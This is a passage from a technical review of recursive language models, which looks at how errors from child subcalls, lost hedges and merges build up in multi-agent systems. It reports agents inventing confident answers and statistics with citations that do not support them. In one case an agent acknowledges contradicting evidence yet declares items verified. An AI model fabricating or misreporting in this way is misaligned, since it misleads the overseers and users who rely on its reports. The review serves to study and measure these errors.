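|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 95.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 45.5% | 83.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.6% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 96.0% |

To check that the family name caused the drop, they edited 130 pages that named the exact disease, making two versions of each. One version replaced the disease's name with its family's name, and the other deleted the sentences that mentioned the disease. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the deletion, so a true and relevant but too general sentence led to more guessing than no sentence. Telling the models to decline when the page gave only a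 broad category did not solve the problem.

These models are small and mostly from 2024, and the test gave them five answers to choose from, which a child in an RLM rarely gets. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from a sample of questions, no model named the exact disease from a page that named only its family. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to an RLM, but the mechanism seems likely to, because most chunks of a long file cover roughly the same topics as the chunk with the answer.

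Some questions also need a reply that answers one part and declines another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where the source text covers only some of what is asked. For example, a child asked for the valve's opening pressure and the date of its last test may find only the date, in which case it should return the date and decline to give the pressure.

### "Only answer if you are confident"

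One line in the RLM system prompt could prevent such reports: "Only answer if you are confident in your answer based on the evidence." It ends each child's prompt in a worked example where the root's code sends batches of documents to children. A child receives this line only if the root copies it from the example. The prompt's other worked examples leave it out. One of them gives a child the first 10,000 characters and asks for "the magic number in the context", which presupposes that those characters contain the number.

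Even the example with the line has a weakness. It asks how many jobs the man who became famous for *The Great Gatsby* had, and a model could try to answer that from what it knows about F. Scott Fitzgerald. Zhang and colleagues tested different sets of worked examples on OOLONG, but every chunk there contains questions to label, so the test can't show whether the line stops children from inventing an answer when a chunk doesn't contain one.

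The closest evidence comes from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026). Setiawan gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) questions with five passages each. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, he replaced the answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different singer's name. The other four passages ranked highly in a search for the question but did not contain the answer. The models should decline to answer in both conditions.

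When the answer was missing, models instructed to decline if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions. Most rarely answered even without the instruction, but on one dataset Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the time without it and 1.0% with it. When a passage supported a wrong answer, the models answered 58.2% of the questions without the instruction and 41.6% with it. Of the answers they gave despite the instruction, 63% repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

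Setiawan explains that such an instruction makes a model check whether the text is sufficient, and a text with a wrong answer looks sufficient. A child that returned the planted name would be reporting its chunk faithfully, so strictly speaking its report would not be false. The same can happen in an RLM when the file contains an outdated document. If maintenance report 4 gives the valve's old setting of 6 bar, its child has good reason to report that figure confidently. A near match is difficult for a similar reason, because the chunk does contain a pressure for a relief valve. The line in the RLM prompt should therefore help most with chunks unrelated to the question, and least with those that almost answer it.

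### Two false answers for every true one

A child that wrongly answers 2% of the time sounds reliable. But suppose one chunk in 100 holds the answer and its child finds it 95% of the time, while each of the other 99 children invents an answer 2% of the time. On average, the root receives 0.95 true answers and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 false ones. The probability that any given answer is right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 1.98) ≈ 0.32

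If one of N chunks holds the answer, the child reading that chunk finds it with probability h, and each other child invents an answer with probability f, then a reported answer is correct with probability h / (h + (N − 1)f). An N of about 100 is realistic, since the RLM that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained made about 98 subcalls per run.

Estimates of f vary widely. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on generated documents. Some questions were unanswerable because they were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. With 32,000 tokens of text and the best settings for each model, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, most of the stronger ones to 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. Qwen3-Coder, which Zhang and colleagues also used,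 did so 12.2% of the time. Finding facts and declining to invent them were separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered about 90% of the questions about a single document correctly but invented answers to about half of the unanswerable ones.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, got a very different result with five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of them made up an answer across 5,760 questions about facts missing from an invented encyclopedia. With independent questions, this would rule out fabrication rates above about 0.05%, but he asked the same questions repeatedly and in several formats, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Newer models probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

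| Rate of invented answers | Basis | False answers from 99 chunks | Chance that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Upper limit from Eliav's result | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1.19% | Best model in Roig's test | 1.2 | 45% |
| 2% | The example above | 2.0 | 32% |
| 6% | Typical strong model in Roig's test | 5.9 | 14% |
| 12.2% | Qwen3-Coder | 12.1 | 7% |
| 25% | Median model in Roig's test | 24.8 | 4% |

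With the best current models, the problem may therefore be small for questions without near matches. But RLMs often use smaller, cheaper models as children, and most files contain near matches. In the drug test, Qwen2.5 7B chose a wrong disease on 2.5% of pages with neither name and on 18.1% of pages with only the family name. If ten of the 99 chunks were near matches and these rates applied, the root would get about four false answers instead of two, and each answer would have a 19% chance of being right.

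With larger chunks, fewer children can invent an answer, but each child is less reliable. Roig found that Qwen3-Coder's rate of false answers rose to 27.5% with 200,000 tokens of text. An input of 3.2 million tokens would produce about 12 false answers if split into 100 chunks of 32,000 tokens, and about four if split into 16 chunks of 200,000 tokens. The larger chunks also raise the risk of missing the true answer, since the model's accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 93% to 82%. Near the limit of the context window, the models in Eliav's test began to refuse instead, in up to 79–90% of cases. A refusal does harm only if the chunk contains the answer.

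The root can use the number of answers as a clue to whether they are right. In the example with the 2% rate, if exactly one child answers, its answer is right 90% of the time. Had the true answer been missed, more than one false answer would usually have arrived. However, only 14% of runs end with a single answer. The 90% also assumes that the file contains the answer, which a root usually doesn't know. If there is a 50% chance that the file doesn't contain it, a single answer is right only 31% of the time, since a file without the answer produces exactly one false answer in 27% of runs.

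### What a child's stated confidence is worth

The root could ask each child how confident it is. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct. Whether a child is calibrated depends on how often the texts it receives contain the answer, and a child's input doesn't show that it is one of 100 children.

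With the rates from the example, a child is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as likely to return an answer when its chunk holds the answer as when it doesn't. If the child assumes that its text is as likely as not to contain the answer, it would put its odds of being right at 47.5 to 1, or 98%. This would be a sensible estimate in ordinary use, where people usually give a model a document because they expect it to contain the answer. The root should start from odds of 1 to 99, so the same evidence gives it odds of 47.5 to 99, or 32%. The root could make this correction in code if it knew the children's error rates, but these vary with the model, the length of the chunk and the question.

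Tests of stated confidence are not encouraging either. Setiawan had his models state their confidence from 0 to 100, then averaged the error rate among the answers that remained as he raised the minimum confidence step by step. The average was 0.434 with the instruction to decline, and comparing the answers with the models' own memory or checking them with a second model did not improve it. A cutoff on confidence would therefore have let many wrong answers through. Confidence may still have been of some use, because the average depends on how often the models are wrong as well as on how well they rank their answers. Rayeed and colleagues instead filtered answers by the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, but this did not solve their problem.

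### What the root could notice

A root that ignores stated confidence can still check the reports for contradictions. Usually only one child reads each chunk, so no other child can contradict its report. The 98 replies of "not found" are compatible with any figure. If the child with maintenance report 17 misses the 9 bar figure and the child with report 52 returns 6 bar, the root receives one answer and no conflict. If both figures arrive, a root that reads them will detect that something is wrong, but not which figure is right. Code may hide the conflict, for example by taking the first reply that isn't "not found".

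Contradictions also expose fewer errors when a question has many answers. If the engineer asks for all the faults in the file, different children can correctly return different faults, so an invented fault looks like one more item. In OOLONG, a wrong label for one line can't contradict the label for another.

The root could also reject implausible values, and probably would if a child reported that a relief valve opens at 900 bar. But children's false answers tend to be plausible because they come from similar documents or from what is typical. When a passage contained a planted answer, the models Setiawan tested declined only 52.4% of the time on simple questions that need one fact, but 81.7% of the time on questions that link two. He suspects that a planted name in the second kind of question often clashes with the other facts around it. A child that returns a single value removes those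 facts, so the root has nothing to check the value against.

The most dependable check is for the root to read the text itself. If three children return a pressure, the root can print three maintenance reports and compare the equipment numbers. This takes little work when few children answer, but a root with thousands of labels can't reread every line without losing the advantage of delegating. The root also has to decide to check, and a child's false report that is short, fluent and not contradicted by any other gives it no more reason to do so than a true one would.

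### How hedges disappear

A child's reasoning sometimes includes doubts that its answer leaves out. Suppose the technician wrote in maintenance report 17 that he set the valve to 9 bar but that his gauge may have been reading high. The root's code has to compare a number with the seal's rating, so the root prompts the child for only the final value. The child's reasoning covers the possible gauge error, but 9 is still its best estimate, so it returns "9".

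The child's uncertainty stays in its own context and doesn't reach the parent. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such losses make whole systems overconfident. A child that finds 9 bar only slightly more likely than 8 bar returns the same report as a child that is certain of 9 bar, so the parent can't tell them apart. A clean format makes this worse, because a number in the right field looks as if somebody had checked it.

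In one example in the RLM prompt, the root's code goes through a book section by section and keeps notes on what the children found. The prompt for the last section introduces these notes with "So far you know that", so if an earlier child had guessed, the last child would receive the guess as fact.

Shi and colleagues found that passing on a signal of the first model's uncertainty made the second less overconfident in every model they tested. They mainly argue for passing along part of the model's internal state, since a single number doesn't show why an answer is doubtful. This doesn't fit an RLM easily, because its root handles reports as text in program variables. The root can instead prompt a subcall to return two fields, one for the value and one for any doubts about it.

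The content of the second field matters. *LProp* (2026) notes that a confidence score doesn't contain the alternatives a later step would need to revise the answer, while a full description makes the input longer. The root has a reason to look for a gauge calibration record if the child returns "9 bar, gauge may read high", but not if it returns "9 bar, 60% confident". *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) adds that a score can remain after its connection to a particular claim is lost. This could easily happen if a child returned ten readings with one overall confidence and the root's code put the readings into separate variables.

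### Where errors begin in systems with many agents

Subcalls produce many false reports. Wrong statements in the summaries accounted for over a third of the compressor errors that He and colleagues classified. But studies that trace errors through complete systems find mixed evidence on whether subcalls are the main source of wrong answers.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems for "deep research", which search the web and write long documents with citations. In each, searchers summarize web pages or extract passages from them, researchers turn this material into notes, and an orchestrator puts together the final document. One system also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The orchestrator corresponds to the root, and the other agents to its children and grandchildren.

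They ran the systems on 20 research tasks and had a judge model, GPT-5 mini, check individual sentences against the inputs of the agent that wrote them. A sentence counted as a fabrication if those inputs didn't fully support it. If the sentence was fully supported, the judge checked whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the sentence kept them. To trace an error in the final document, they tested the orchestrator's sentence first. If it failed, they assigned the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, they did the same for the agent that had supplied the supporting passage.

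| System | Orchestrator's sentences with mistakes | Sentences with mistakes one level below | Final errors that began at the orchestrator | Fabrications among final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 70.8% (researcher) | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 61.6% (reporter) | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 50.0% (researcher) | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher or reporter directly below it, yet most errors in the final document began with the orchestrator. Many of these were missing or incomplete citations, which have no counterpart in an RLM that returns a short answer, so the fabrications matter more here. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues traced 200 errors to the orchestrator, of which 30% (about 60) were fabrications, and 35 to the researchers, of which 37% (about 13) were fabrications.

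The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share of the errors. If a researcher invents a statistic without a citation and the orchestrator copies it, the orchestrator fails the test for using uncited material, and the search stops before it reaches the researcher. AI-Q's orchestrator had about 140 citation errors, and some of them may hide content that its researchers invented. More than half of the sentences sampled from the researchers contained something their inputs did not support. The judge also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

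Besides passing on its subcalls' mistakes, the root makes its own. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, which runs on a small open model, often invented a statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. In one run, Qwen3-Coder, as the root of an RLM, had the finished list in a variable but typed out a wrong answer instead. An RLM's root has fewer chances to invent something, though, because it can merge results in code and return a variable, whereas an orchestrator writes pages of prose from its notes.

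Agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. These agents most resemble the leaves of an RLM, but their low error rates don't show that leaves are safe, because they summarized pages that a search had already selected as relevant. In the valve example, 99 of the leaves have to answer a question about a document that doesn't contain the answer, and the study did not test that situation.

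In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied what happens after an agent makes a mistake. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 1,828 successful and failed runs of multi-agent systems, and it found 3,044 local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. An orchestrator or planner intervened in only 9.8%, and 17.6% of the errors carried into later work uncorrected. Most of the rest had no real consequences. In one run, a browsing agent returned mutually inconsistent claims about places, and the agent that received them accepted them without comment.

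An RLM's child can correct itself too, but only before it returns its report. After that, only the root or another subcall can catch an error, and these figures suggest that parents don't often catch one. The figures may understate how well a current root would do, since most of the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asked why nobody catches the errors that cause failures. They had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and mark where the first fatal error entered, each later point where an agent reused it, and the point where the failure became visible. Agents reused the error at a median of five points before the failure became visible. In the runs with human labels, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions made despite adequate information started 42% of the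 failures, and fabrications started 26%.

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still declared the gyms in question verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an orchestrator changed the next step but kept the false belief behind it.

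These numbers cover only failures, so they don't measure how often agents catch errors in time. Wang and colleagues also didn't have humans check the annotations, though in the runs that had a human label, Claude's starting point was within one step of it 59% of the time. In many of these systems, agents work for a long time and exchange messages, so they have many chances to see evidence against an error. An RLM with one level of subcalls has fewer chances, because a false report can pass from a child to a variable, then through the merge into the answer, while the evidence against it stays in a chunk that no other call reads.

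## How errors build up with the number and depth of calls

If parent calls seldom catch false reports, the number of false reports in a run matters. Suppose a run has n leaf calls, each is right with probability p, their errors are independent, and the final answer is right exactly when every leaf is right. The final answer is then right with probability pⁿ. With 100 leaves, that probability is 37% if leaf accuracy is 99%, and 90% if leaf accuracy is 99.9%.

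When errors are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−nq), where q = 1 − p is a leaf's error rate and nq is the expected number of errors in the run. A 90% chance of success requires nq to be about 0.1, so in a run with 1,000 leaves, each leaf can be wrong only about once in 10,000 answers. If all 1.1 billion people in the ten-level HCH tree had to be right, each could be wrong only about once in ten billion answers for the same 90% chance.

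When errors cluster, the formula underestimates the chance that every leaf is right, because many of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. Suppose the children misread 2% of the chunks in handwritten files and none in typed files, and half of all files are handwritten. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance that all 100 leaves are right is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 57%.

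The exponent should also count judgments rather than calls. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder make hundreds to thousands of subcalls on a simple OOLONG task, while GPT-5 made about ten, although both had the same lines to label. Smaller batches require more calls, but they add errors only if the error rate per line stays the same or rises, and shorter inputs usually lower that rate.

### What one mistake does to the answer

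In most tasks, one wrong leaf does not ruin the whole answer. The table compares four kinds of task, each with 100 leaves and a 1% chance of error per leaf.

| Task | What a leaf contributes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation that uses every value | One value | Right in 37% of runs |
| Search | The answer (one leaf) or "not found" (the rest) | Right in 99% of runs, if no other leaf invents an answer |
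| Count, with errors as likely to add an item as to drop one | One item or none | Exactly right in 46% of runs, within two in 98% |
| List of pairs | Whether one user qualifies | Perfect in 37% of runs, but with about 98% of the correct pairs on average |

The condition in the search row is hard to meet. With the rates from the relief valve example (95% for finding the answer, 2% for inventing one), the chance that the search returns the true answer and no invented ones is 0.95 × 0.98⁹⁹, or 13%. Errors therefore still compound in a search, but they do so across the 99 leaves that should decline to answer. If those leaves invent an answer only 0.05% of the time, the chance rises to 90%.

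Errors partly cancel in a count. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, of which 200 record leaks, and the children overlook 5% of the leaks and mistake 1.25% of the other entries for leaks. On average they miss ten leaks and add ten false ones, so the total is typically off by only about four even though about 20 labels are wrong. The chance that all 1,000 labels are right is less than two in a billion. A comparison tolerates even more error. In the OOLONG run, for example, the root gave the right answer after labelling less than a third of the questions.

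Errors cancel only if they go in both directions. If the children mistake 5% of the other entries for leaks, they add 40 false leaks and miss 10 real ones, so the total comes to about 230, a bias of 30. More data doesn't help, because in a log 100 times as long, the random error would grow about tenfold, from 7 to 69, while the bias would grow a hundredfold, from 30 to 3,000. Children that share a model and a prompt are likely to misread an ambiguous entry in the same way, so bias is the greater worry in an RLM.

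In a list of pairs, each error lowers the score but doesn't make the whole list wrong. A pair is correct only if both users belong on the list. If a tenth of the right users are missing and as many wrong ones have taken their place, 0.9², or 81%, of the listed pairs are correct, and the F1 score is also 81. The effect of an error also depends on the condition. Some OOLONG-Pairs questions ask for users with at least one abbreviation question, and others for users with exactly one. If a child misses 10% of abbreviation questions, a user who asked three of them drops out of the first kind of list only once in 1,000 times, because the child has to miss all three. For the second kind, one relevant error is enough to misjudge a user, so a user with ten lines, each with a 1% chance of such an error, is misjudged almost 10% of the time.

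### λ-RLM: fixed operators instead of written code

Errors can come from the root of an RLM as well as from its leaves. The root writes its own code, which can crash, cut the text in the wrong place or stop too early. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces λ-RLM, which replaces the model-written code with a fixed program. The system is named after the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that builds every computation from functions.

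The program consists of eight operators. Split cuts a text into pieces, Peek extracts a passage, Map applies a function to every item in a list, Filter keeps the items that meet a condition, Reduce combines a list into one value, Concat joins texts, Cross forms all pairs from two lists, and the eighth operator calls the model.

1. The program measures the input and reads its first 500 characters. One model call uses this to choose a task type from a menu of six, including search, aggregation and pairwise comparison.
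2. If the input fits in the context window, the model answers directly.
3. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up the merge for that task type. It also calculates k, the number of pieces per split, and τ, the longest text that a leaf may receive.
4. The program splits the input into k pieces, and splits those again until each fits the limit.
5. A subcall answers each leaf, and the merges combine the answers level by level up to the top.

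For an input of n tokens, the depth d is log_k(n/τ), rounded up, and the tree has k^d leaves. The number of model calls is therefore known in advance, and the run always ends. In a worked example, Roy and colleagues split 131,000 tokens of OOLONG questions into five leaves. Each leaf returns a count per category, and code adds up the counts, which takes six calls and costs $0.17. They contrast this with an RLM run that cost $1.12 and failed, but that run was on an OOLONG-Pairs question. Zhang and colleagues' RLM run on an OOLONG question like the one in the example cost $0.38 and gave the right answer.

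The fixed program goes through the text only once, which makes omissions harder to correct. If a report on one chunk shows what to look for in others, the program can't return to those it has already read with a better question.

### The accuracy bound

Let a be the probability that a leaf is right and m the probability that a merge turns correct inputs into a correct result. Roy and colleagues derive that λ-RLM is right with a probability of at least

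a^(k^d) × m^d

The first factor is the pⁿ from above, with n = k^d leaves. The derivation assumes that leaves with separate chunks err independently and that a model's accuracy never improves as its input gets longer. It covers the worst case, where every leaf must be right, so the true accuracy can be much higher on other tasks.

Here, m covers omissions like those in the pump example as well as the reliability of the arithmetic. Such omissions lower m even if the merging code is flawless, whereas Xu and colleagues count them in their task term.

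Roy and colleagues also conclude that λ-RLM's accuracy falls only as a power of n, while a single call's accuracy falls exponentially. This doesn't follow from the bound, whose first factor also falls exponentially because the number of leaves grows in proportion to n. They get the power law by using the depth where the number of leaves should be.

Their own model of context rot shows how much this matters. They assume that one call on n tokens is right with probability A₀ρ^(n/K), where A₀ is the model's best accuracy, K is its window and ρ is a decay factor below 1. A leaf with τ tokens is then right with probability A₀ρ^(τ/K). If there are n/τ leaves, the probability that all are right is

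(A₀ρ^(τ/K))^(n/τ) = A₀^(n/τ) × ρ^(n/K)

The decay is the same as for one call, but accuracy is now multiplied by A₀ once per leaf instead of only once. On these assumptions, splitting the text can't help with a task that needs every leaf. It can help if some leaves may be wrong, if the text doesn't fit in the window at all, or if accuracy falls faster than exponentially with length. Xu and colleagues had to assume this faster-than-exponential fall to prove that splitting eventually does better than a single call.

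### How many merges have to succeed

The second factor in the bound, m^d, counts one merge per level, but a level usually contains several. If the tree splits into ten pieces twice, ten merges on the lower level each combine ten leaves, and an eleventh combines their results. Let P_d be the probability that a tree of depth d gives a correct result when all its parts must be correct. The top merge needs k correct subtrees, so

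P_d = m × (P_(d−1))^k

Expanding this down to the leaves raises m to the power of the number of merges, 1 + k + … + k^(d−1) = (k^d − 1)/(k − 1). Roy and colleagues use the same number in their theorem about cost. The table shows the difference for 64 leaves that are always right and merges that are right 98% of the time.

| Pieces per split | Depth | Merges | Accuracy with the depth as exponent | Accuracy with the number of merges as exponent |
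|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 89% | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 96% | 83% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |

For merges that fail independently, the published bound is therefore too high, and a real run can fall below it. Using the depth as the exponent gives the right result in some cases. If exact code does the merging and the reports lose nothing, m = 1 and the exponent makes no difference. At depth 1 there is only one merge. The depth is also correct if all the merges on a level fail together, for example because they share a faulty instruction. In a search, only the merges between the leaf with the answer and the root have to work, so the depth is the right exponent for merges, but the leaf exponent should then be 1. The published formula requires every leaf to be correct but counts only one merge per level.

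A similar mistake in the planner affects how the system runs. The planner adjusts the split until a^d × m^d reaches an accuracy target, which was 80% in the experiments. With five leaves at depth 1 and an exact merge, a leaf accuracy of 85% meets the target, but the chance that all five leaves are right is 44%.

The table also helps in choosing between deep and flat trees. Roy and colleagues prove that splitting in two takes the least compute, but it also requires the most merges, and each merge can fail. A flat tree needs only one merge. If code does the merging, adding more inputs doesn't make the merge less reliable. But a model would have to read all 64 reports at once, so it would probably be less reliable than when it merges two.

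### Results for λ-RLM

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with the ordinary RLM on four tasks, using nine open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model served as both root and child, and each score is the average of two runs. λ-RLM did better in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

| Task | RLM | λ-RLM | Models for which λ-RLM was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 26.6 | 36.8 | 8 of 9 |
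| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | 7 of 9 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 9 of 9 |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | 5 of 9 |

λ-RLM won all 12 comparisons with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the middle group, and 6 of 12 with the strongest. Averaged over the tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B from 13.8 to 35.7, but Llama-3.1-405B only from 55.3 to 57.9. Roy and colleagues explain most of its seven losses by what strong models do with freely written code, such as going back over a repository several times or cutting it up by function.

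A further experiment, using Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, changed one part of the system at a time. The full system scored 48.3. The score fell to 24.1 when the model wrote its own code, and to 43.6 when a model did the merging. For this model and task, code errors lowered the score far more than merge errors did.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper's summary gives larger gains than its scores for the individual models imply. On S-NIAH, for example, it gives a gain of 19.7 points, while those scores imply about 10. On three of the four tasks, the scores for Qwen3-235B on its own (44.0, 0.1 and 24.0) are the same as those Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-5. The algorithm also sends any input that fits in the window straight to the model, so Llama-3.1-405B, whose window is 128,000 tokens, should have gained almost nothing on inputs up to that length. But its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose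 from 0.2 to 64.3, so the experiments must have used some other rule.

It is still plausible that weak models benefit from not having to write code. Zhang and colleagues found in small trials that Qwen3-8B struggled as an RLM because it lacked coding ability. This benefit should shrink as models get better at programming, and current models are much better at it than any of these nine.

The experiments don't test the accuracy bound. On inputs like the one in the worked example, λ-RLM uses a few leaves and a single exact merge, so the depth and the number of merges are the same.

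### More levels in the original RLM

Zhang and colleagues varied the recursion depth from 0 to 3 and got opposite results with their two models.

| Task | Root model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
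| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

When the maximum depth is 2 or more, the root can choose between a plain subcall and a child with its own programming session. The system prompt recommends the session only for complex subtasks, so some runs with a maximum depth of 3 may never have gone beyond the first level.

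With GPT-5, more depth mostly helped or made little difference. Each level can still add errors, but a new level also changes the accuracy of the answers below it. Suppose a plain child labels a whole batch correctly 90% of the time. A child with its own session could split the batch into ten parts, each of which a grandchild gets right 99.5% of the time. All ten are then right 95% of the time. The extra level raises accuracy if the child's code works in more than about 94.6% of cases, since 0.946 × 0.951 is 0.90. If the code fails one time in five, accuracy falls to 76%.

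Zhang and colleagues found syntax errors far more often in Qwen3-Coder's runs than in GPT-5's, even among runs that ended with the right answer. They blame these errors for Qwen3-Coder's worse results at greater depth, because each child with a code session can make them too. This would account for much of the difference between the two models. It fits the results on OOLONG, where Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 26.0, but it can't be the full explanation, because adding the second level raised the same model's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 23 points. Writing code probably helps a child find one fact in many documents, but adds a risk of errors for little benefit when the child only has to label short questions.

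Some of the differences are too small to interpret. OOLONG has 50 questions, so GPT-5's rise from 56.0 to 58.0 amounts to one question. Qwen3-Coder's fall of 22 points amounts to 11 questions, which is more than chance would usually produce. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so GPT-5's steady rise there suggests an improvement but doesn't establish it.

### A reproduction in which depth did harm

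*Think, But Don't Overthink* repeats part of these experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each condition was a single run on 20 questions.

| Task | Model | Without RLM | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

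Greater depth also increased DeepSeek's time per S-NIAH question, from 3.6 seconds on its own to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2.

On S-NIAH, DeepSeek's score fell from 100 without recursion to 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2, which corresponds to zero, three and six failures. If two levels of recursion had no effect on reliability, a difference at least as large as zero versus six failures would occur about 2% of the time. If the second level had no effect, a difference at least as large as three versus six would occur about 45% of the time. These runs are therefore fair evidence that the RLM did harm on an easy search, but weak evidence that the second level added to the harm. Kimi's score was the same at both depths.

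In the best-known failure, the program had to find a number hidden in the text but returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable. The paper attributes the error to subcalls whose answers were no longer based on the text, but it shows only the program's final output, so the error may have come from a subcall or from the root call. The question asked for the "special magic numbers for unknown", apparently because a script had failed to insert the word that the number belonged to. A call with no matching passage would have had little to base an answer on except the phrase "magic numbers".

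Many of the other failures were not reading errors. Without an RLM, DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations instead of using the short format that the scoring required, although it had found the answers. Its rise to 42.1 with an RLM therefore came mostly from better formatting. In one of Kimi's runs, the program returned a line of code that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer.

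Zhang and colleagues ran into the same weakness in the Qwen3-Coder runs they collected to train a smaller model. The root misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of its turns and the marker for returning a variable in 13%. Such failures build up with depth even if every child reads perfectly, because each new session has to return its result. If each session independently fails to do so 5% of the time, at least one of ten sessions fails in about 40% of runs.

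The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On OOLONG, a second level hurt DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3-Coder, and only GPT-5 did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues originally wrote the system prompt for GPT-5 and had to change it for Qwen3-Coder. *Think, But Don't Overthink* describes no such change for its models. Its OOLONG texts were also shorter, with between 1,000 and 65,000 tokens, while the main RLM experiments used 131,000. Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 alone only above about 16,000 tokens. On shorter texts, a good model makes few mistakes that splitting the text could prevent, so the new errors from code and formatting determine the result.

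### Whether isolation contains a mistake

Yang and colleagues respond to the worry about accumulating errors by pointing out that a model that writes all its reasoning in one long context can also carry an early mistake through to the end. They add that when a child returns, the program deletes its working, so mistakes in that working can't mislead the parent or the other children, which they call a partial mitigation.

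The isolation between calls is only partial, because the child call's conclusion still reaches the parent. If the child corrects a mistake before returning, isolation keeps the confusing steps out of the parent's context. If it doesn't, the parent receives a wrong answer without the working that might have revealed the error.

In one of their experiments, they trained a small model to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Each call fixes one more variable and passes the simplified problem to a child. If the child returns "Yes", so does the parent. If it returns "No", the parent tries the opposite value. One false "Yes" from a dead end, a branch with no solution, therefore becomes the final answer even when every parent above it follows the procedure correctly. If a search meets 200 dead ends and the model gets each one wrong 0.5% of the time, it has only a 37%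 chance of avoiding a false "Yes". A false "No" is less dangerous because it matters only when it rules out the last branch that leads to a solution. The trained model got 98% of easy problems and 95% of medium ones right, but only 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. It had seen no hard problems in training, so both the unfamiliar difficulty and the longer searches contributed to the drop.

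A second experiment compares isolated contexts with one long context. Tiny models learned to determine who can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board by reproducing an exact solver's search. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search 91.8% of the time, against 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one context. On searches longer than those in training, errors still built up despite the isolation, and the rates fell to 38.5% for the recursive model and 1.0% for the other.

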